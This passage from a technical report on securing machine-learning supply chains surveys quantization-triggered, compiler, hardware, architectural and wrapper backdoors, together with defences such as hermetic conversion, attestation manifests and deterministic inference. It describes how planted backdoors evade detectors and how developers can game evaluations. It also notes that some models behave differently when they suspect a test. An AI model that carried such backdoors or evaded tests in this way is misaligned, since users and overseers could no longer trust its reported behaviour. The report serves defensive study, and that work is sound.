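where $L_{\text{good}}$ measures how far the model is from behaving well.

4. Publish $v$. Every $v_i$ rounds to the same number as $w_i$, so quantization brings back the misbehaving model.

GGUF's k-quants are harder to attack because the rounding of each weight depends on the others in its block, so nobody can compute exact intervals. Egashira and colleagues used narrower, approximate intervals, which kept most of the rounded weights unchanged. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model in a common 4-bit format. They trained a separate model for each behaviour.

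| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security flaw found | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model looks better than the original on code security, which could tempt people to choose it. An attacker could also target nine GGUF formats at once with one set of weights, though usually with a weaker effect.

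In this scenario an honest third party runs an unmodified quantizer, so hermetic conversion offers no protection. Pinning the quantizer even lets an insider know in advance which rounding to aim for.

One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantization, which pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount depends on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked well for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but it began to reduce the quality of Llama 3.1, for which 0.0001 was enough. In a hermetic job, the developer has to record the noise seed. An insider who knows the seed beforehand can allow for the noise, so the developer should draw the seed only after A2 has fixed the checkpoint.

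Attacks have since become stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) first makes a model harmful at both full and quantized precision, then removes the harm at full precision only. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested this attack on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. Quantization raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0.45% to 100%.

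Their defence treats the full-precision model as a reference, since it behaves well. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and, at each layer, compares the outputs of the full-precision and quantized versions for the same input. It then adds back the difference in the directions where the two differ most. If $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the two versions of a layer and $P$ projects onto those directions, the repaired layer is

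$$f^\star(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P.$$

The most thorough version of this repair reduced Gemma's refusals to 0.22%. In the worst result among the four models in the main tests, an attack still worked 11% of the time. Seo and colleagues also tried an attack that plants a few extreme weights, which make the quantizer round others to zero.

| Defence | Success of the extreme-weight attack |
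|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QuantGuard, an earlier defence that adjusts the rounding | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small version | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.3% |

The full repair increased the average size of a quantized model from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB, and the small repair increased it to 2.9 GiB. The results are good, but Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and hides the difference on harmless prompts. The repair restores full-precision behaviour, so it can't remove a backdoor that already works at full precision.

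Quantization also does not reliably remove such backdoors. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized their edited models, the backdoor either kept working or disappeared along with much of the model's usefulness.

### Compilers, chips and model architecture

A compiler rearranges calculations to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a simple example:

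$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\Rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2.$$

The two sides are algebraically equal but can differ in floating point. In tests with three compilers, the original and compiled models' outputs always differed, but by less than one millionth. Their predictions on 100 random test inputs were the same, so a developer who ran this check would see nothing wrong.

The attack amplifies these small differences inside the network when a trigger is present. Chen and colleagues tested it on six models with official, unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing, but after compilation it worked every time. The researchers also found inputs that change the predictions of 31 of 100 popular public models after compilation. Nobody had planted these triggers. They work when a model is almost undecided between two answers,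 so they are better evidence of fragile predictions than of sabotage.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) uses differences between chips to make a model give conflicting predictions for the same chosen input. The conversion attestation should therefore name the target chip, and the developer should test the model again before serving it on a different one.

Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a malicious compiler adds a trigger detector to the model's *computational graph*, the list of operations the model performs, without changing accuracy on clean inputs. A hermetic job that runs only an approved compiler blocks this attack unless the approved copy is compromised. SLSA's example of a compromised build tool is a copy of tar, a standard packing program, that adds a backdoor to every executable it packs. SLSA's remedy is to check the provenance of build tools as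 carefully as that of any other input.

An attacker can also put the extra branch into the architecture before training. In an experiment by Langford and colleagues, which Childress and colleagues report, such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after all the weights had been reset and the model retrained on clean data. The success rate of an ordinary weight backdoor fell below 2%. Restoring an earlier checkpoint after a break-in therefore doesn't remove the backdoor if the branch is in the training code. In a user study by the same group, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

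Format conversion is another opportunity for tampering, because some export tools write the model's whole computation graph into the new file. A developer can compare the graphs before and after conversion and ask for an explanation of every new operation. Protect AI, a security company, scans public models for suspicious branches and has flagged some, but Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

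### Templates, wrappers and metadata

A *wrapper* is a script that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer. It reads settings from configuration files, or metadata. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, leave the weights untouched and hide a switch in these two files. The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker, and the metadata contains two hashes, $a$ and $h$. The switch turns on only if

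$$\text{HMAC}_k(\text{marker}) = a \quad \text{and} \quad H(\text{wrapper}) = h,$$

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key $k$. The wrapper then changes the answer after the model has written it, for example by adding text at the start.

Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen deployments of open and closed models. A trigger placed only in the metadata or only in the wrapper also worked but was easy to spot. When the condition was split across both files, an inspector who looked at only one saw little of interest. The weights' digest stayed correct throughout.

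The attack's practical weakness is that the key isn't in the published files, so the attacker has to supply it on the machine that runs the model, for instance as an environment variable. Someone with that much access may have easier options. Adding an instruction to the template needs no key, and the model receives that instruction with every request.

### What a hermetic conversion stops

For most of these attacks, the outcome depends on whether the harmful part was already among the approved inputs.

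| Attack | A hermetic conversion | An independent reconversion |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved converter, compiler or calibration text | Blocks it | Exposes it |
| Approved converter that is itself compromised | Runs it as declared | Exposes it only if the verifier uses a separately built converter |
| Converted model edited in storage | Leaves a digest that no longer matches | Exposes it |
| Checkpoint swapped or edited before A2 | Carries it through | Gives the same bits |
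| Weights prepared for a known quantizer or compiler | Activates the harmful behaviour | Gives the same bits |
| Extra branch in the approved architecture | Carries it through | Gives the same bits |
| Malicious template or wrapper among the approved files | Packages it as declared | Gives the same bits |

Reconversion is still worth doing because it takes so little compute. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, and simple rounding passes over those weights only a few times. Compiled models are harder to compare because, even without tampering, a compiler may choose different routines on another machine. The developer can avoid this by saving the compiler's choices and giving them to the verifier.

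### Checks from the first save to GPU memory

The best protection against substitution is for the control plane to hash each checkpoint as soon as the job writes it and send the digest to an outside party. Once all 100 digests are fixed, A2 must refer to one of them, or to a merge of several, and any later edit causes a mismatch. The attacker then has to alter the weights inside the running job or make the job load an altered file. Per-step state hashes would further reduce the opportunity for tampering, but an outsider can check them only if the run is reproducible.

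For an ordinary run, the developer could at least repeat the last interval, since retraining from step 990,000 takes 1% of the original compute. The new weights would all differ slightly from the original ones, but a direct edit like those in *TrojanMaxxing* might stand out as a few weights with much larger differences. This check is untested and would miss an edit made in an earlier interval.

Attestation A3 also needs more detail than in the reference design, which listed only a checkpoint, a converter and a model. A fuller version could look like this:

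```
A3  CONVERSION    signer: build platform
    inputs        checkpoint a613   converter 08e7   settings 77b0
                  calibration text e4a9   tokenizer 2f6c
                  template 8d13   wrapper b3fe   metadata 90ad
    target        GPU model, driver version, compiler version
    output        model 4dd9   release manifest c05e
```

Release manifest c05e lists the digests of the model and every file that ships with it. The serving program should refuse to start if a file is missing, altered or not on the list. This stops someone from pairing a good model with an old tokenizer or a new template, which separate signatures on each file would allow. Arif and colleagues propose a similar check on the wrapper while the model is running, along with a record of its behaviour. A wrapper that was malicious when the developer approved it will pass both checks. But templates and wrappers,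 unlike billions of weights, are usually short enough for a person to read in full.

The last opportunity for tampering comes when the serving machine loads the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, and an attacker can still change the weights afterwards, on their way to the GPU. Their system hashes the weights on the GPU instead, much as *Sentry* does. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, so after fine-tuning it only has to rehash the parts that changed. They say this cuts signing from minutes to seconds. They also mention less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which seems optimistic because it would mean hashing over 1 TB per second, roughly the speed they give for reading GPU memory.

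Serving software sometimes rearranges or quantizes weights as it loads them, so the bytes in GPU memory no longer match the file. The check has to run before that step, or the manifest needs a second digest for the changed weights. Spoczynski and Melara likewise call for a new measurement and signature after every transformation. Their system can't yet prove that the check ran as reported, because that depends on an Intel feature for connecting protected virtual machines to GPUs, which they list as a future capability. Without that proof, an administrator of the serving machine can skip the check and report that it passed.

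## What a hermetic evaluation shows about the released model

Suppose the test in the reference design has 500 questions and model 4dd9 answers 400 of them correctly. Report 19ab gives a score of 80%, which is above the pass mark of 78%, so the developer releases the model. Attestation A4 links the score to one exact file. A user who relies on the score still needs to know how the job produced the answers and whether the developer discarded other results.

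### The evaluation manifest

The short version of A4 lists only a model, the test questions and a grader, which is the program or model that marks the answers. The score depends on more than that, so a hermetic evaluation needs a digest or an exact value for each of these inputs:

| Input | What can go wrong if the developer leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Converted model | The score may belong to the full-precision checkpoint, which can behave differently |
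| Tokenizer, prompt template and wrapper | The test may use a template that users never get |
| Inference engine, its settings and the GPU type | Rounding differences change some answers |
| Sampling settings and random seed | A rerun draws different answers |
| Test items and answer key | Someone can drop hard questions or change the key afterwards |
| Grader and pass marks | A more lenient grader raises the score of an unchanged model |

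A fuller A4 could look like this:

```
A4  EVALUATION    signer: build platform
    inputs        release manifest c05e   model 4dd9
                  engine 7fa2   engine settings 15cd
                  sampling settings and seed a86b
                  test questions b75c   grader 62f0   pass marks d04e
    target        GPU model, number of GPUs, driver version
    outputs       transcripts e2b7   report 19ab
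```

Release manifest c05e covers the tokenizer, template and wrapper. The transcripts contain the model's complete answers, so anyone who has them can repeat the grading without running the model. If the grader is an ordinary program, the new marks should match the original ones exactly.

According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a seed fixes the random draws only if the generator starts afresh under a known algorithm. Otherwise the record has to include the generator's internal state at the start of the answer.

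The evaluation job must also be unable to change the model it tests. SLSA advises isolating tests from the output artifact. This isolation matters more than usual here because coding tests run programs the model has just written. The evaluation job should therefore get a read-only copy of the model, and the release step should take model 4dd9 from the conversion job's output.

### Graders and tools that need the network

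Many tests use another language model as the grader. If another company serves that model through an API, the job needs network access and no digest identifies the grader. The provider can replace the grader between two evaluations, so the scores may differ even though the tested model is the same.

A developer can avoid this by using an open-weight grader, whose files it can pin, though the best available grader may not be open. Alternatively, a hermetic job can produce the transcripts, and a second job can send them to the outside grader and log each reply. The evidence for the marks is then weaker than the evidence for the transcripts, because it consists only of a log. A verifier can read a sample of the transcripts to check whether the marks were reasonable.

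Tests of agents are harder to make hermetic because an agent may search the web or install software. The developer can provide recorded pages and a fixed set of packages, but the agent may request a page that nobody recorded. In a hermetic job that request has to fail, which can penalise a sensible approach to the task. With live access, the pages change and the agent may find the test's answers online. A developer who allows live access has to log every request and response, and should not call the result hermetic.

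### Inference that changes with the batch

The other requests in a server's batch can change a model's answers through rounding, just as they can change synthetic training text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on scores by giving two models the 1,319 grade-school maths problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling added no randomness.

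| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed with the load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

The score hardly moves, so a developer could ignore the effect for most purposes. But if a verifier repeats the test and a few dozen answers differ from the saved transcripts, she can't tell whether the server was busier or someone altered the model.

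Inference is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same output bits whatever else is in the batch. The serving engines SGLang and vLLM offer a mode for this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials of several prompts. Normal mode produced 18 different outputs in one test, while deterministic mode produced a single output in every test.

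These modes are slow because they use a single conservative GPU routine for each operation. Xin and colleagues found that they take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Many of the faster routines already add each request's numbers in a fixed order. The output varies because the engine picks different routines for different batches. Detent finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them before the server starts. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

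The manifest should record the fixed values, since Detent's outputs match only when the model, hardware setup and values are the same. In the GSM8K experiment, Detent produced identical text at the two higher loads, but its text could differ at the lowest load, for which the researchers had tuned it differently.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, so that a protected request always occupies the same row and width. Its main version adds 0.5–0.8% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch and has less than half the latency of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It guarantees equal outputs only between runs with the same batch size.

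Outputs can still vary when questions are tested one at a time. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt four times on an H100 GPU, with no other requests in the batch, and got two different texts. At one point a candidate token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed its ranking against a rival token, and the texts diverged from there. Turning off one attention library made the runs identical.

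An evaluation should have a server to itself. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the throughput of a whole batch fell by 56% when one request that needed deterministic output was added to ten that didn't. Mixed traffic can also make outputs nondeterministic. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave different random samples whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

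The slowdown is a much weaker objection here than it was for reproducible training. A test of 500 questions is small enough that a developer can usually run it even in the slow modes.

### Why a repeated score cannot identify the weights

If a model answers a proportion $p$ of questions correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

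or about 1.8 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 80% will therefore score between roughly 76.5% and 83.5% on 95% of such tests. A different model with a true rate of 81% has nearly the same range. To distinguish the two reliably, a verifier would need about 25,000 questions for each.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three CPU setups, using 500 prompts per test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

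Suppose the verifier repeats the same 500 questions with deterministic inference. An unaltered model will again get exactly 400 right, but another model may too. If the other model's true rate is also 80% and its errors are independent, it has about a 4.5% chance of getting exactly 400 right. An attacker who edits a few weights has a much higher chance of matching the score, because edits like those in *TrojanMaxxing* barely change a model's scores on ordinary inputs.

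Comparing full transcripts is stricter than comparing scores, and comparing token probabilities is stricter still, since a changed weight will usually alter the last few bits of those probabilities even when the answer stays the same. But a hidden branch that stays inactive on the test questions may leave the probabilities unchanged. The digest covers every weight, whether or not the test uses it, and takes far less work to check.

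### Testing one model and releasing another

A developer can release the wrong file by mistake. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the risk that staff deploy an inadequately evaluated model because they received a different model than they expected. The promotion gate exposes this error by comparing the model digest in A4 with the digest in the release package.

The gate has to compare the settings too. A developer could test a model with a template that tells it to refuse dangerous requests, then release the same weights with another template. Both packages would contain model 4dd9, but their release manifests would differ. Later fine-tuning also produces a new digest, and the old report doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model.

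Customers who use a model over the internet have no model file to hash. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that a provider can serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. These customers therefore need both A4 and a signed statement from the serving machine that gives the digest of the weights in use.

### Many runs and one report

Suppose the model's true rate is 77%, just below the pass mark. It would pass a single test of 500 questions about 32% of the time. If the developer runs ten tests with different questions, the model has about a 98% chance of passing at least one. The developer can then publish only the best report, and its attestation will still be true.

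A register of runs would expose this. Before each evaluation starts, the control plane adds a numbered entry to an append-only log, with the digests of the model, the test and the settings. At release, the gate requires the outcome of every entry for model 4dd9, including runs that crashed. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of the security of AI payment agents, keeps a more detailed ledger, in which each call to a model has its own entry with an identifier, token counts, the cost and the digest of the raw response. Such a ledger would also show whether someone had repeated individual questions until the model got them right.

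The developer should also fix the rules in advance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the digests of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software. It stores the manifest in a public log, so it cannot secretly change the rubric after seeing the results. A model developer could publish the digests of its tests and pass marks in the same way.

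The manifest should also state how the developer averages the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a rate of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. The same transcripts could give a different figure if the categories were weighted differently.

A register covers only the platform that keeps it, so a team with a private copy of the weights can try many tests elsewhere and register only the one it expects to pass. An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing new questions after attestation A3 has fixed the model.

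### Test questions in the training data

If the training data contain some of the questions with their answers, the model can score well from memory. Suppose it has memorised 50 of the 500 answers and gets 77% of the others right. Its score is

$$\frac{50 + 0.77 \times 450}{500} \approx 79.3\%,$$

which is enough to pass.

A verifier can detect such a leak using the data manifests from the earlier stages and the digest of the test. If she has access to the files, she can search the raw snapshot and the packed shards for every test item, and use the digests to check that she is searching the data the developer declared. Developers already do this kind of search themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes decontamination, the removal of test material, for both pretraining and post-training data.

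An exact search misses paraphrased and translated test items. It also misses test items in data the manifest doesn't list, such as web pages a model reads during reinforcement learning, unless the training log contains those pages.

Keeping test questions secret protects an evaluation better than searching the training data for them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* comes with a public test set and warns that a model trained on it can overfit. Once developers begin training models on the set, the paper's plan is to hold back a new labelled round, publish only its inputs and announce the dates of the evaluation period.

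### Scores that feed back into training

In the reference design, evaluation comes after training, but in practice developers use scores throughout a run. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe automated tests at every checkpoint and human raters whose judgments steer later updates. They note that someone who manipulates the test data, or a rater who rewards wrong answers, can influence the model. An attacker can therefore affect training through the evaluation system without touching the training data or code.

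Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score, even if the developer is honest. Suppose the developer tests all 100 checkpoints on 500 questions and picks the one with the highest score. If every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. The real bias would be smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to miss the same questions. The developer can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

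The training log has to show where scores led to decisions. Each interim evaluation needs its own attestation, and the log can then refer to it by digest:

```
step 800,000   remaining data replaced    reason: report c7d4
end            checkpoint a613 chosen     reason: reports 6d3c, rule 9b2f
```

Here 6d3c is the digest of a list of all 100 checkpoint reports. A verifier follows these references to see which tests the developer used. If test b75c is among them, the final score of 80% is not independent evidence, because the developer has already used that test to shape the model. The verifier cannot detect an unlogged decision that somebody made after looking at a score. Restricting access to the final test until training ends is a better safeguard, and the register of runs can show that nobody used it earlier on the platform.

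### Attested evaluation

The build platform signs A4, so an outsider has to trust the platform's administrators. She can repeat the test only if she has the weights and the questions, and both may be secret. The test could instead run on protected hardware that signs the scores, as Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested in 2024.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It works as follows:

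1. The protected machine starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. Both parties check its signed measurement before they send anything.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The machine hashes them, runs the test in a sandbox and produces one overall result. The sandbox prevents the test code or the model from interfering with the measurements.
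4. It signs a statement that links the result to the digests of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. Later, a protected serving machine checks that its model has the same digest. With each reply, a user gets a signature that links the reply to the audited model and its score.

The evaluation hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer, so running it doesn't leak the test. The final step also addresses providers that test one model and serve another.

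The prototype ran on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with the 4-bit model. The GPU in the comparison ran a 16-bit version.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Unprotected, 4 CPU cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Unprotected, 8 CPU cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| Unprotected GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

By the prices in the table, inference on the protected machine costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but this matches the unprotected machine with four cores. Protection reduced speed by about 10% on the same number of cores, and roughly doubled the price because the enclave needs a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take more than three days, compared with about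 41 minutes on the GPU.

Newer hardware removes much of this handicap. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found protected inference workable on a single GPU, with a clear increase in latency and a steady loss of throughput. On the eight-GPU machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPUs release their encryption keys only after a remote verifier validates evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPUs. An attested evaluation on such a machine could test a large model without shrinking it first.

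Which version of the model is audited matters for security as well as speed. The prototype's optional preparation step quantizes the model and signs a link between the quantized and full versions, so that a developer can deploy the full model based on an audit of the quantized one. Schnabl and colleagues treat that audit as a valid approximation. The quantization attacks that Egashira and colleagues tested show why users should not accept this approximation and why the audit has to cover the version they get.

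Cheaper schemes don't use the protected machine. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes an observer program that signs digests of the code and settings, along with the reported scores and a record of processor and memory use. Someone who invented a score for a large experiment would also have to produce plausible hardware activity. The observer must never access the dataset, and the signed record doesn't include a digest of it, so a developer who wanted to prove which questions the evaluation used would have to add one.

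Trusted hardware does not prevent selective reporting. A developer can run ten attested evaluations and publish only one, unless the machine sends every result to the public log or the log lists each run before it starts.

### Triggers that tests miss

A faithful score describes the model's behaviour on the test. If a model does nothing harmful in 500 tests, the true rate of harmful behaviour on similar requests could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would give up to 6,000 harmful answers a day.

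A planted trigger is harder to find than a rare fault, because the attacker can choose one that no ordinary test contains. A string of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values, so trying them all is impractical. A backdoor with such a trigger may need only a few hundred poisoned documents and leave benchmark scores unchanged. Pinning the test more carefully doesn't help, because a hermetic evaluation repeats the same questions, and if they don't contain the trigger, every run will miss it.

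Some models also say they suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score is a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

Evaluation is still good at catching gross substitutions and errors. If someone replaced model 4dd9 with a cheaper one whose true rate is 70%, the chance of it reaching the 78% pass mark on 500 questions would be less than one in 10,000. A damaged file, a mismatched tokenizer or a broken converter would usually lower the score even more. An attacker who swaps the checkpoint before A2 therefore needs a replacement that passes the tests.

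Evaluation can also catch attacks that pass through a hermetic conversion, if it tests the right behaviour. A developer who tested only the full-precision checkpoint of Egashira and colleagues' attacked Llama model would see unusually secure code, but running the same coding tasks on the converted file would expose the attack.
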